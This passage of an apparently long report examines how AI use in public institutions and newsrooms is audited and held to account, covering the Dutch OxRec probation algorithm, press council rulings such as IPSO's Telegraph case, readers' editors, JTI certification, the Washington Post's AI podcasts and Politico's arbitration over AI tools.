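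The audit clearly led to the pause. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid attributes the decision to the report's critical conclusions and to talks with the inspectors. No journalist had exposed the faults beforehand, and no court had ruled on them. The service also accepted all five recommendations, which include regular retraining and testing, checks of the software after every change, and a progress report every six months.

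The government intends to bring OxRec back once the service has made all the improvements and verified the whole software, because it believes a properly used algorithm makes advice more consistent and efficient. It promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. By early December, neither the government nor the service appears to have published the update or announced that OxRec was back in use, so the pause has probably lasted almost ten months.

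### Whether anyone can trace the people affected

The inspectors did not examine how the wrong estimates affected the service's advice, or what prosecutors and judges did with that advice. Every probation report gave OxRec's percentage and category, and the inspectors found references to OxRec in 97 published judgments. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so there must be others.

An estimate that was too high could have contributed to stricter conditions or a longer sentence for someone who had not been detained, and one that was too low could have helped a prisoner get out early. But a judge also considers the crime, the person's history and other factors, and a probation worker may have ignored OxRec in any given case.

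The government says nobody can now establish whether the faults changed any advice, let alone any sentence. The state secretary explained that advice always rests on human judgement, which can't be reconstructed afterwards. Asked whether there were any known cases of people who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier sentence, the state secretary said no, according to Tweede Kamer. That answer provides little reassurance, since the government had just explained why such a case could not be demonstrated.

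The state secretary is right that nobody can know what a probation worker would have written in 2021 if the screen had shown 38 percent instead of 45. But it should be possible to find out how many people the software put in the wrong category, and who they were. Each report contains the percentage and category, and the service told the inspectors how often its staff's judgement matched them. If it has also kept the answers to the 13 questions, it could run them through the corrected formula. The result would be incomplete, because the software never recorded severe mental disorders, but it would be a count of real people, unlike the current figure, which is based on 2.9 million imaginary ones.

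The service could then identify the cases where the category was wrong and the worker had agreed with it. The faults are most likely to have affected the people in these cases, and their lawyers could judge whether the probation report had influenced the sentence. In the DUO case, the government repaid every penalised student without asking for proof that the profile had caused the penalty. It has announced no comparable step for the people OxRec assessed, and there is no sign that it has told any of them that their percentage was wrong.

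## Press council rulings on AI

Press councils have much less access to evidence than the Dutch justice inspectors, who read the probation service's source code and did not need its consent. A council rules on complaints about journalism, usually after publication, and beyond the article itself it normally sees only what the publisher agrees to show it. Councils have made few rulings on AI so far. The most instructive is a British case from 2026 in which AI probably played no part.

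### Who pays for a council and who sits on it

Publishers' and journalists' organisations generally set up a press council, pay for it and agree on the code it applies. *Get on TRACK*, Koene's 2025 study of councils in the European Union, describes the usual arrangement, in which one body, made up of media organisations, raises the money and a second decides the complaints. Governments often contribute part of the budget.

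Most councils include some members from outside journalism. Germany's has none, and in Austria and Luxembourg only the chairs of the complaints committees are outsiders. Critics say a council of journalists has a conflict of interest when it judges other journalists.

The Austrian press council has a small staff for its caseload. According to its *Tätigkeitsbericht des Österreichischen Presserats für das Jahr 2025*, six associations of publishers, editors and journalists run the council, and its office has a staff of two. Its three panels, called senates, dealt with 503 cases in 2025. Nearly all their members are journalists, many from competing papers.

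This makes a council fairly independent of any one newspaper but not of the industry. A newspaper facing a complaint does not choose its judges, limit what they consider or decide whether they publish a ruling, though it can usually refuse to take part. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had more control over the auditor it hired. The owner of krone.at, the website of Austria's biggest newspaper, has not accepted the council's authority to arbitrate, although a journalist from the paper sits on one of the senates and its editors have answered questions at a hearing.

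Councils mostly wait for complaints. More than half of those in Koene's study accept them from anyone, and the others require the complainant to have a personal or collective interest in the case. Koene warns councils against taking up cases on their own initiative, because the industry might accuse them of being selective. But if no reader notices that a newspaper has misused AI, no one is responsible for checking.

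Press councils usually sanction a newspaper by publishing their ruling and asking or requiring the newspaper to do the same. Koene found provisions for fines in only two EU countries, Bulgaria and Denmark. The German council grades its criticism from a note to a formal disapproval to a public reprimand. Publishers there promise in writing to print its rulings.

### Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk

On 25 May 2025, the Telegraph published an online article about a couple who earned £345,000 a year and were struggling with higher private school fees for their three children. The article supported a wider argument about a controversial government policy. Ian Fraser, a freelance journalist, did not believe the family existed and complained to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the main press regulator in the UK.

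IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026) sets out his reasons. The family photographs were agency stock pictures from 2012 and 2014. He found no trace of the couple online, and the dates of their moves between countries were inconsistent. They had also supposedly balked when their gardener's bill rose from £230 to £245 a year, which seemed odd given that income. Several other people had raised concerns, and there was public speculation that AI had created the story.

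The Telegraph removed the article after seven hours, before it knew of the complaint, and interviewed nine people in an internal investigation. On 18 June it published an apology. It admitted that the pictures were stock photographs and that it could not verify the details, but it denied that AI had created the story. IPSO then asked how the article came to be published. The paper declined to explain, because its investigations were confidential and it had already apologised.

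IPSO's complaints committee therefore had the article, the apology and the paper's letters, but no notes, drafts or interviews with staff. It still upheld the complaint and found a serious failure to take care. The code requires newspapers to take care not to publish inaccurate information, and the committee expected the publisher to "demonstrate what steps they have taken" to comply. The Telegraph had shown no evidence of adequate checks. It had also realised within hours of publication that it could not stand by the story, so proper checks beforehand would probably have exposed the problem.

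The committee also had to decide whether the article was inaccurate, which was harder because nobody had proved that the family did not exist. Two errors were certain. The photographs showed other people, and the paper blamed the gardener's bill on a subediting mistake. For everything else, the committee relied on the fact that the paper had lost confidence in the whole article and no source had corroborated any of it. It considered this enough to call the article significantly inaccurate.

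The committee found the Telegraph's apology insufficient. The paper did not know which other details were wrong, so it could not tell readers, and the committee attributed this to the original lack of care. The committee ordered the Telegraph to publish the ruling as a separate online article, with a link in the top half of the homepage for 24 hours.

### What IPSO could not find out

A trade journalist found out more than the regulator did. Tobitt reported in Press Gazette (*Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published*) that a real journalist had written the article after a telephone interview. A public relations agent had arranged the call for Saltus, a financial planning firm whose research on school fees appeared in the story. The man on the phone gave a false name, and the journalist seems to have believed him.

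Tobitt does not say who confirmed this, but a detail in IPSO's ruling supports it. The Telegraph explained that the gardener's bill in the article did not match what the interviewee had told its journalist, so there must have been an interviewee. Readers correctly sensed that something was seriously wrong with the article, though AI was probably not the cause.

IPSO could have written almost the same ruling if a language model had invented the family, because it asked what the paper had done to check the story. A paper that had done too little was in breach whether or not it had used AI. This is the main advantage of putting the burden of proof on the publisher, since a newspaper can easily deny using AI and an outsider can rarely prove that it did.

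For the same reason, IPSO could not recommend a specific remedy. A newspaper deceived by someone it interviewed by phone needs to check its interviewees' identities, while one whose staff generate case studies with a chatbot needs rules about chatbots. IPSO also could not find out whether the same man or the same agent had supplied other stories.

IPSO handled missing evidence better than Australia's Ombudsman did in the 2017 Robodebt investigation, because IPSO counted the gap against the organisation that should have had the evidence.

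But the council's method works only once someone has a reason to doubt a story. The Telegraph had already conceded that it could not verify this one. An AI-written article with no visible mistakes would probably attract no complaint, so nobody would ask how the paper had checked it. A less scrupulous publisher could also describe checks it had never made, and a council that sees only letters would struggle to detect this.

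The Telegraph seems to have suffered little for refusing to explain itself. IPSO did not cite the refusal as a reason for a tougher sanction, and it gave the paper some credit for removing the article quickly and apologising when deciding how prominently the ruling should appear. But because of the refusal, the ruling contains nothing to dispel the suspicion about AI except the paper's own denial.

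It is also hard to credit the ruling with changing how the paper works, because The Telegraph reminded staff of good practice and held training sessions on case studies while the complaint was still open. The complaints may have prompted some of this, but IPSO did not conclude the case until February 2026, more than eight months after Fraser wrote to it.

### Pasta pictures and an invented mother in Germany

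The German press council has ruled on material that AI undoubtedly produced. In 2023 the magazine Lisa published a special issue with 99 pasta recipes, using software to generate both the recipes and the pictures. Deutscher Presserat's *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden* (2023) announced a reprimand for the pictures. The press code already required newspapers to label symbolic illustrations as such, and the council decided that the unlabelled pictures misled readers.

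The council found nothing wrong with the recipes, because the code does not require publications to label text. This is a slightly strange result for a cookery magazine, since readers might reasonably assume that somebody had cooked the dishes, and a recipe with the wrong quantities could do more harm than an artificial photograph of the meal. The council's announcement does not mention whether anyone tested the recipes.

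In September 2024 the council added a passage on AI to the preamble of its code that makes signatories responsible for all editorial content, including artificially generated content. It decided not to require labels on AI text. Its spokesman, Manfred Protze, explained in Deutscher Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024) that when the council judges a complaint, it does not matter who made an article or with what tools. He considers pictures different because an artificial image must not give the impression that it shows reality.

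Text can create a false impression too, as a reprimand in March 2026 showed. Business Insider's German site had published a first-person account of finding it fulfilling but lonely to work from home with a toddler. The named author was an AI. According to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026), the council found breaches of the duties to be truthful and to take care, and considered the case very damaging to the credibility of the media. It also found a breach of the duty to correct, even though the site had deleted the text. Deletion alone does not tell people who read an article that it was false.

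The two decisions on text are compatible because a recipe implies nothing about who wrote it, whereas a personal account is worthless if the person does not exist. Many cases will fall between them. A newspaper might let a chatbot write a news report, check the facts and publish it under a real reporter's name. In June 2026 taz ran a commentary on articles secretly written by AI, prompted by a case at the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel. The German council does not appear to have ruled on that case, and it is unclear whether it would consider a real person's byline on AI-written text false.

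EU law has not settled the question either, because the AI Act's exception for text under editorial responsibility is close to the German council's position.

The council issued 19 reprimands in March, including the one to Business Insider, after dealing with 136 complaints. Most of the other reprimands concerned familiar failings such as invasions of privacy, poor research and hidden advertising.

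### Few cases in Austria and Switzerland

None of the cases that the Austrian council summarised for 2025 was about AI, but one of its decisions would be a useful precedent. The newspaper Kurier had published what looked like a new interview with Clint Eastwood, but a freelance journalist had assembled it from his past remarks. The publisher's lawyer argued that the paper was not at fault because it could not have expected such a mistake from an experienced journalist. The senate rejected this, since any newspaper could otherwise escape responsibility by blaming its freelancers. The same reasoning would also make it hard for a newspaper to escape responsibility by blaming its software.

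The senate also did not need to decide whether the editors could have spotted the problem. This made it stricter than IPSO, which based part of its ruling on the Telegraph's failure to check. Under the Austrian approach, even a newspaper with excellent checks would be responsible for a quotation a chatbot invented.

The Austrian council, too, expects newspapers to label symbolic pictures, whether or not AI made them. In a letter, Österreichischer Presserat (2026) told the weekly Der Grazer to remove or label an old stock photograph of a nearly empty shopping street. The photograph did not involve AI, but readers can mistake an ordinary photograph for evidence as easily as an artificial one, as the Telegraph's pictures also showed.

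The Swiss Press Council (Schweizer Presserat) had received no complaints about improper use of AI by the end of 2025, according to its annual report. It received 178 complaints of all kinds that year. The council published a guide to AI for journalists in early 2024 and decided in autumn 2025 to revise it because the technology was changing quickly.

This is weak evidence that Swiss newsrooms use AI well. Mistakes with AI are common enough elsewhere that Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list, from the Mississippi Free Press to The New York Times. Swiss readers may have had less to complain about, or they may not have noticed the mistakes. Fraser is a journalist and knew how to trace a stock photograph, but few readers would go to that trouble.

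Complaining to the Swiss council has also become harder. It had a record backlog of 162 cases at the end of 2025, and a case took a year and a half on average. To reduce the number of complaints, it now charges private individuals 100 francs for their first complaint of the year and more for each further one, whereas the first two used to be free. It has also cut the deadline for complaining from three months to 20 days, except for people whom an article directly affects. The shorter deadline seems particularly unsuitable for AI cases, because a reader who discovers after two months that a columnist never existed will be too late to complain.

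### How press codes deal with AI

Press councils disagree about whether AI needs its own rules. The Flemish council was the first in Europe to add an AI guideline to its code, according to its former secretary-general, Pieter Knapen. *Media councils are developing guidelines on AI and ethics*, an article by AIPCE, the European alliance of press councils, quotes his description of the guideline: editors are always responsible for what they publish, and they should be open with the public about their use of AI.

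Frits van Exter, as chairman of the Dutch council, argued that no new rule was necessary because somebody has to answer for an article whether the editor-in-chief, an intern or a chatbot wrote it. IPSO takes a similar view. Steigenberger, in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, explains that IPSO's existing code covers everything a newspaper publishes, whatever tools the staff used, and that readers can complain if they suspect that AI produced an article or its sources.

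| Council | Separate rule on AI | What it expects of editors |
|---|---|---|
| Flemish | Yes | Responsibility for all content, openness about AI |
| Impress (UK) | Yes, from a review in 2022–23 | Transparency about AI |
| German | A passage in the preamble | Responsibility for AI content, labels on AI images but not on text |
| Dutch | No | The same responsibility as for any other journalism |
| IPSO (UK) | No | Accuracy and source-checking, whatever the tool |

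All five hold the publisher responsible in some form, but they disagree mainly about disclosure. Suppose a newspaper publishes an accurate article and hides that a chatbot wrote it. A Flemish reader could complain about the concealment, but a British reader who complained to IPSO would probably have to show that the article was misleading in some way.

The Flemish rule offers readers more, but it is harder to enforce. To find a breach, the council has to establish that the newspaper used AI, a question IPSO avoided. The paper may deny it. A council could respond as IPSO did and expect the paper to produce a reporter's notes or earlier drafts. That would be reasonable if there were specific grounds for suspicion, but not if a reader merely thought the prose sounded mechanical.

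The Dutch and British approach is easier to apply and will not go out of date when the software changes. But it treats AI use as the newspaper's private matter unless something goes wrong. These councils offer no remedy to someone who wants to know how much of a newspaper AI writes.

Reporters Without Borders initiated the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, a statement of principles for newsrooms. Ricardo Gutiérrez, general secretary of the European Federation of Journalists, regretted that the charter did not mention the role of press councils in judging whether the media use AI ethically.

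### Whether anyone listens to press councils

Koene, secretary of the Dutch council, asked people in 18 EU countries about the strengths and weaknesses of their councils. They included council members and staff, editors, publishers and academics. She approached 263 people, and 144 contributed. She interviewed 101 of them, four supplied only contacts or documents, and the rest answered in writing.

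Most participants valued self-regulation and preferred it to government regulation. But they thought that the public barely knew the councils existed, that the councils were too passive, and that their rulings could lack nuance. Many called the councils "toothless tigers" because a newspaper can ignore a ruling without serious consequences. One risk was that a council with too little influence becomes an alibi that lets the industry appear accountable.

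Koene presents the study as practical advice, not science, and it should be read that way. The EU paid for it, and she has a professional interest in councils being worth keeping. People who work with councils probably think better of them than the average reader does, and those who declined to take part may have cared less about them. The study's criticism of councils is therefore stronger evidence than its praise. It collected opinions about effectiveness but did not measure whether newspapers made fewer mistakes after a ruling.

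Some evidence suggests that newspapers at least publish the rulings. In Switzerland, 18 of the 20 complaints that the council wholly or partly upheld in 2025 led to a published summary, although the council cannot force one. Basel Aktuell ignored two requests, and 24 heures did not publish its ruling either. Koene's participants also said that journalists take complaints seriously and find them unpleasant, and that newsrooms often discuss them. These effects are plausible but hard for outsiders to see.

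Complainants can be less impressed. In *Climate misinformation and press regulation*, Goodall describes taking fifteen alleged errors in a Daily Mail article on wind power to IPSO. Almost a year later, IPSO ordered the paper to amend one sentence. Goodall was an unsuccessful complainant, and the campaign group that published his account, Hacked Off, is a critic of the British press, so neither is neutral. But the delay was similar to the one in the Telegraph case, and an AI system could produce many articles in that time.

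### Why councils have so little access

Most of the people Koene consulted did not want press councils to have the powers of a state inspectorate, such as the power to demand prompts, drafts and software logs and to fine a newspaper that refused. They thought publication should remain the only sanction, because anything stronger could lead to censorship or make journalists censor themselves.

One reason for restraint is that sources may not talk if they expect a regulator to read a newsroom's AI logs. A promise of confidentiality from the council would help only if sources believed it and also believed that no court or government could later get the material from the council.

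The other reason is that industry bodies can ask their members to cooperate, but compulsory access would probably need a law, which the government could later change. Denmark shows how state pressure can grow. Its voluntary council collapsed after publishers and journalists fell out, and a council with a legal basis replaced it. More recently, an official committee recommended that the government appoint a media ombudsperson who could also act as a criminal prosecutor. Critics objected almost immediately.

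Many of Koene's participants welcomed a legal basis, as long as the industry decided the details and the state did not interfere with the substance. In Ireland, membership of the council strengthens a newspaper's defence in some libel cases, which encourages it to join without giving anyone the right to search its files. Lithuania goes further and denies a reduced rate of VAT to publications that an authorised body finds in breach of professional ethics. A hostile government that gained influence over that body could use such a rule against a newspaper.

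These are good arguments against letting a regulator browse a newsroom's records, but they are a much weaker defence of the Telegraph's silence. According to IPSO, the paper relied on the confidentiality of its internal investigations and did not claim that an answer would expose a source. The interviewee had agreed to appear in a national newspaper, supposedly under his own name and with pictures of his family.

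Without names or logs, IPSO could still have learned from the paper whether anyone had checked the man's identity, who had chosen the photographs, and whether staff had used AI at any stage. A council could require answers to such questions as a condition of membership, except where a reply would identify a confidential source, and treat any other refusal as a reason for a more prominent ruling. It would still have to take the answers largely on trust, but a newspaper that lied would risk one of its own staff telling Press Gazette.

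## Readers' editors, certification and newsrooms' own tests

A readers' editor can ask a newspaper's staff questions like those the Telegraph declined to answer for its regulator. Some news organisations call this person a public editor or news ombudsman. A news organisation can also invite an outside firm to certify its procedures, or test an AI tool itself before releasing it. All three methods can examine a newsroom more closely than a press council does, but the newsroom or its owner decides whether to use them.

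### Who appoints a readers' editor

The Guardian's readers' editor reports to the Scott Trust, which owns the paper. When the trust filled the post in 2016, Press Gazette noted that the Guardian had no outside regulator and dealt with all complaints itself, which makes the post matter more there than at most British papers. Under its governance framework, the trust appoints the readers' editor for three years on the advice of the editor-in-chief (Scott Trust, 2025). The editor-in-chief also sits on the trust's board, and so has a say in choosing the person who will judge the paper's journalism. But a critical readers' editor reports to a body that can dismiss the editor-in-chief.

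A reader who disagrees with the readers' editor can appeal to a review panel, which the trust also appoints on the editor's advice. Under its terms of reference (Scott Trust, 2023), the panel considers only breaches of the paper's code of practice, not of the paper's wider guidance. It therefore could not consider a complaint that staff had broken guidance on AI unless they had also broken the code.

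NPR, the American public radio network, pays for its public editor, and its chief executive chooses the person. Kelly McBride, a senior vice president at the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, has held the role since 2020. NPR's *What is a Public Editor?* promises her complete freedom to choose her subjects and investigate complaints. Her job at Poynter probably protects her more than that promise does, since she would still have a career if NPR ended the arrangement.

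The Canadian public broadcaster CBC offers the strongest protection of the three. *Annual Report of the Office of the Ombud, English Services* (Bertrand, 2026) includes the rules for the post. A committee of four selects the candidate, and two of its members, including the chair, come from the public. The term is five years and can be extended by up to five more. CBC can end the contract early only for gross misconduct or a breach of its code of conduct. The Ombud cannot take another job at CBC for two years after leaving, and so has less reason to please managers in the hope of a promotion.

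### What a readers' editor can find out

Readers' editors work mainly by interviewing people. After a listener complained that an NPR story about the Lebanese singer Fairuz portrayed Israel unfairly, McBride spent more than an hour on a video call going through the seven-minute story with the listener (McBride, 2026, *How important is terrorism in a story about a Lebanese music icon?*). She then consulted several academics and asked the presenter how she had decided what to include.

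The same method would help with a story written by AI, because a readers' editor could ask who had used the tool and who had checked the result. But while a presenter can explain why she left something out, nobody in the newsroom can reliably say why a language model did. Someone would have to test the model to find out whether it often makes such omissions.

A readers' editor cannot enforce recommendations. McBride made more than a dozen suggestions to the newsroom in 2025 and repeated four as priorities in a new year's column (NPR, 2026). Most of CBC's changes also come without a formal ruling. In the year to March 2026, Bertrand's office received 11,096 comments and complaints and completed 23 formal reviews, five of which found a breach or room for improvement. Complaints led CBC to correct or improve a story in 55 cases that year. That is a small number for so many complaints, although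 many were about opinion or were part of organised campaigns.

None of the reviews Bertrand describes concerns CBC's own use of AI. Nearly 60 people did complain about fakes made by others, such as websites misusing the CBC logo and deepfake videos of the prime minister advertising cryptocurrency. Two advocacy groups used AI to analyse CBC's coverage of the war between Israel and Hamas, in one case over more than two and a half years, and alleged systematic bias. Bertrand also thinks CBC should update its ten-year-old journalistic standards, and names AI as perhaps the most obvious reason.

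The Ombud can act without waiting for complaints. For the 2025 federal election, Bertrand appointed 16 people to follow CBC's coverage for 29 days. A similar panel could look for patterns in AI-assisted journalism that no single complaint would reveal, but the Ombud's authority covers what CBC publishes and does not clearly extend to the software used to produce it. Complaints can also fail to reach the office. From August to October 2025, a fault in the Ombud's online form blocked people's messages, and nobody noticed for two months.

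Tracey Compton, the Indianapolis Public Editor, has directly reviewed newsrooms' use of AI. She covers the city's news outlets in an 18-month pilot run by Poynter. Grants from two foundations pay for the pilot, according to Poynter (2025), so she is more independent of the newsrooms than an editor on their payroll. In a column for Poynter (2026), she interviewed newsroom leaders and compared their policies. Most described a cautious approach, using AI mainly for transcription. She found no public AI policy on the Indianapolis Business Journal's website.

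The review gives local readers a useful guide to what each newsroom promises, but Compton did not test whether staff keep those promises. Her account of Black Indy Live, the city's most enthusiastic user of AI, shows the limits of relying on interviews. Its editor told her he had stopped using an AI newsreader because OpenAI discontinued its video generator, Sora. But the column dates the newsreader to 2017, several years before Sora existed, so part of the story must be missing.

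### How many are left

Poynter (2026) reports that the United States has only a handful of public editors. According to Poynter's *Public Editor Project*, NPR is the only national outlet that still employs one, and The New York Times, The Washington Post and ESPN have given theirs up. After the Times abolished the post in 2017, the trade magazine CJR reported that such jobs were becoming more common in other countries.

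A reliable worldwide total of readers' editors is hard to find. ONO, the international association for the profession, has members at organisations including the BBC, the Asahi Shimbun in Japan and Media24 in Africa. But it also admits standards editors, who maintain ethical practice inside newsrooms, so counting its members would overstate the number of people whose main job is handling complaints.

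### What a certificate covers

The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), set up by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, uses outside auditors to certify news outlets. An outlet first answers 130 questions about how it operates, which shows where it falls short of the standard. It can then publish its answers. According to the JTI, an outlet that wants a certificate hires an auditing firm. The firm checks the answers over one to three months and issues the certificate only if the outlet meets all the requirements.

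The outlet therefore chooses the auditor, starts the process and, as the client, presumably pays. But the auditor must be accredited. The Alliance for Audited Media was the first American firm to qualify, under an international standard for certifiers. Raji and colleagues found that AI audits mostly lack this safeguard.

The Journalism Trust Initiative says more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries take part, but that total includes outlets that have not passed an audit. Capacity4dev's *Brochure*, which gives an older total of 1,500, says CBC and other well-known participants use the standard to assess themselves.

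The certificate covers less than its publicity sometimes implies. When the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2022) announced that it had earned one, its press release included a claim that audiences can rely on the reporting of any outlet that meets the standard. The Journalism Trust Initiative is more careful, explaining that standards of this kind usually deal with processes and documentation and do not try to standardise intellectual work. An auditor can confirm that a newsroom has a procedure for corrections without establishing whether its articles are accurate.

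CEN's *Journalism Trust Initiative* (2019), a standard for certifying news outlets, is particularly weak on AI. It appeared three years before ChatGPT, and its main subjects include an outlet's editorial mission, ownership, management and sources of revenue. These are worth checking, but an outlet could have exemplary answers on all of them and still have a chatbot that invents quotations. The Alliance for Audited Media now promotes a separate certificate for the ethical use of AI, which its chief executive, Richard Murphy, discussed on the podcast The Media Copilot. Publishers would have less need for this second certificate if the first dealt thoroughly with AI.

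No outlet appears to have publicly failed a JTI audit. This is only weak evidence that the audits are lenient, because outlets can use the questionnaire to find and correct their faults before hiring an auditor. Outlets that know they would fail can also choose not to apply, and any that do fail have no obvious reason to announce it. Without a published count of refusals, readers cannot tell how demanding the auditors are.

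### The Washington Post's AI podcasts

On 10 December 2025 The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", a feature that uses AI to turn its journalism into audio programmes tailored to each listener. Staff had already tested the scripts in three rounds, marking each one publishable or not. Between 68 and 84 percent failed, depending on the round, according to internal documents described by Tani (2025) in *‘Iterate through’*. The news site TheWrap later put the figure at roughly two-thirds, which matches only the round with the lowest failure rate.

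These percentages may overstate how many scripts had serious faults, because the Post wanted a complete list of problems and told its testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. But even if half of the failures in the best round were undeserved, about a third of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish. Tani does not report how many scripts the testers read. Four staff members described faults ranging from mispronunciations to invented quotations. The tool also sometimes presented a source's opinion as the paper's own.

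The internal review concluded that further small changes to the AI's instructions were unlikely to help much and might add risks. The product team still recommended launching the tool with a label warning of possible errors, and promised to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom. Karen Pensiero, the paper's head of standards, told colleagues that the mistakes had been "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wanted to withdraw the tool immediately.

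The Post did not dispute the figures in its public reply. A spokesperson told Tani that digital products normally go through a "Beta" stage, when customers try them before a full launch, and that the podcast carried that label. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that the paper planned to continue. *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (Chappell, 2025) reports that the Post had also told users on a help page that this was not a traditional editorial podcast.

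This defence would be reasonable for an awkward app menu, but it is much weaker for invented quotations, because the people misquoted have not agreed to take part in a trial. Tani was more sympathetic to the general strategy and thought the Post was forward-thinking to try several products and see which worked.

The testers had the highest level of access, since they could run the system as often as they liked, and they seem to have judged it honestly, but they lacked the authority to stop it. In Amsterdam, the team behind Smart Check knew that the city would cancel the model if it had bias they could not correct. At the Post, product managers could launch despite a bad result. The paper had no ombudsman who could independently ask why on readers' behalf. Readers learned about the tests only because someone showed the results to a reporter.

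### Tests and rules at other newsrooms

Some newsrooms have more permanent arrangements for testing. The BBC's responsible AI team includes specialists in evaluation and data science, while a separate editorial policy unit is responsible for the principles that AI must not undermine. The Indian news site Scroll has limited how much AI-assisted work its staff have to review, because checking it was wearing them out. The Reuters Institute describes both arrangements but gives no results showing whether they reduce mistakes.

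Few newsrooms' written AI rules explain how anyone will enforce them. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), cites three academic papers that together covered 97 policies. The policies commonly asked for human supervision, but few set out a clear way to provide it. In the review, working group member Claudia Báez warns about the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, where false AI-generated material went unnoticed for months.

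The Danish group JP/Politikens had been working on responsible AI with four universities since 2019, but in May 2025 its newspaper Politiken published an AI-generated fact box that gave an author the wrong prizes and books. The paper had its own approved tool for making fact boxes from its archive. Tests of that tool could not have prevented the error, because someone used an open AI tool instead and nobody checked the result.

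Suppliers may also change a tool after a newsroom has tested it. CNTI cites research on 16 AI tools in which most of the contracts let the developer change the terms without notice.

### Who discovers the mistakes

Tobitt's running list in Press Gazette of AI failures, which had 30 entries on 18 September 2026, gives some idea of who catches them. The table counts each entry once, under whoever the entry says first noticed the fault or raised it publicly. Entries that don't make this clear go in the last row, even where one could guess.

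| Who found the fault | Entries |
|---|---|
| Journalists at other outlets | 8 |
| Readers or other members of the public | 4 |
| Someone whose name or work the article used | 2 |
| The outlet itself | 2 |
| A press council, readers' editor or certifier | 0 |
| Not stated | 14 |
| **Total** | **30** |

Journalists elsewhere found eight of the 16 faults with a known discoverer. Some of the classifications are debatable. Two of the eight entries concern the same fake freelancer, Margaux Blanchard, and Wired had removed its own Blanchard article before Press Gazette exposed the others. Three of the 14 entries with an unclear discoverer refer to a longer Press Gazette story, so journalists elsewhere could have found as many as 11 faults.

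The list includes only failures that became public, and the publication that compiled it also uncovers such failures itself. Both facts probably inflate the share of discoveries credited to journalists. A newsroom that catches an invented quotation before publication usually has no reason to tell anyone. The Toronto magazine The Grind is on the list because it had to delay an issue after its editors realised that freelancers had sent them AI-written articles.

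The list is also incomplete, because it omits the Washington Post podcasts and the AI-written account of motherhood for which the German press council reprimanded Business Insider. The zero therefore does not mean that councils never deal with AI. Councils usually learn of problems from complaints, so even a full list would show few that they discovered themselves.

Many of the known cases came to light through carelessness or luck. Bristol Live left a chatbot's offer of alternative headlines at the end of a Facebook post, where readers saw it. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a columnist only when the name on an invoice did not match. Convincing fabrications take more work to find. A journalist at the Dutch newspaper NRC found quotations he could not verify in 15 of 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor of the paper. Vandermeersch admitted that AI had invented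 quotes.

The New York Times once argued that critics on social media could replace its public editor. At least four of the faults on the list came up first on social media, which gives this argument some support. Margaret Sullivan, a former Times public editor, disagrees. In *Bring back the public editor! (No, I don't want the job.)*, she argues that a public editor can question the people in charge, get answers and publish them where the original article appeared.

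The novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss noticed that an article on the year's best books in the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar had misdescribed his book, and asked whether AI had written the article. The magazine corrected the text without answering him. It admitted using AI only after the broadcaster NOS asked.

Outsiders often find the first mistake, but only the newsroom can easily check everything else it has published. After critics pointed out errors in one AI-assisted article on the technology site CNET, its editors audited all 77 such articles and corrected 41. Business Insider's American site started with two essays by Blanchard, investigated further and removed 38.

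## The arbitration over Politico's AI tools

At The Washington Post, an editor who wanted to withdraw the faulty AI podcasts had no power to do it. Journalists at Politico, an American political news outlet, were able to challenge two AI tools because their union contract limited how management could introduce AI. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. Six months later the company agreed to shut down one tool and not to revive the other.

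### How labour arbitration works

When an American union thinks an employer has broken their contract, it files a formal complaint, called a grievance. If talks fail, the contract usually lets the union take the dispute to a neutral arbitrator chosen by both sides. Witnesses normally testify under oath, and each side can question the other's witnesses. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds both sides, and courts can overturn it only on narrow grounds. The union and the employer usually split the arbitrator's fee.

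A recent case unrelated to AI shows how the procedure works. The Washington Post dismissed the columnist Karen Attiah over her social media posts. Her union, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild, also represents Politico's journalists. The union and the Post jointly appointed Espinosa as arbitrator and agreed that she would decide whether the paper had "good and sufficient cause" to dismiss Attiah (Espinosa, 2026, *In the Matter of the Arbitration*). At the hearing, the paper called three witnesses and the union called two, including Attiah. Both sides then filed written arguments. According to Fortune (2026), Espinosa decided that the Post had not proved gross misconduct and ordered it to reinstate Attiah with back pay.

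An arbitrator therefore gets better evidence than a press council usually does, but can enforce only what the two sides have written into their contract.

### What Politico had promised

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News formed a union, the PEN Guild, in 2021. In 2024 they ratified their first contract, which contained two promises about AI.

Politico had to give the union, the PEN Guild, 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduced AI tools that would "substantively materially impact job duties" or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The NewsGuild is the PEN Guild's parent union.

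The second was about journalism. Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human* reproduces the clause, which required "Politico or its employees" to follow the outlet's "standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight" when they used AI to assist in newsgathering. It defined newsgathering broadly, to include the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information".

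Many newsrooms have similar principles in their AI policies, but staff can't usually take an employer to arbitration for ignoring a policy. Putting the principles in a contract made them enforceable. It also allowed management to argue that a tool did not affect anyone's job or that it was not newsgathering.

### The two tools and their errors

Politico used the first tool, Live Summaries, to cover the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that October, publishing AI-generated text near the top of the homepage during the events. On the day of the hearing, the union gave examples of the tool's mistakes in NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and the tool also attributed political actions to the wrong people.

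The union's accounts of what happened next differ slightly. Before the hearing, the union complained that Politico had quietly removed the errors. After the award, it said that the errors "were not corrected". Both could be true if Politico deleted the text without publishing a correction.

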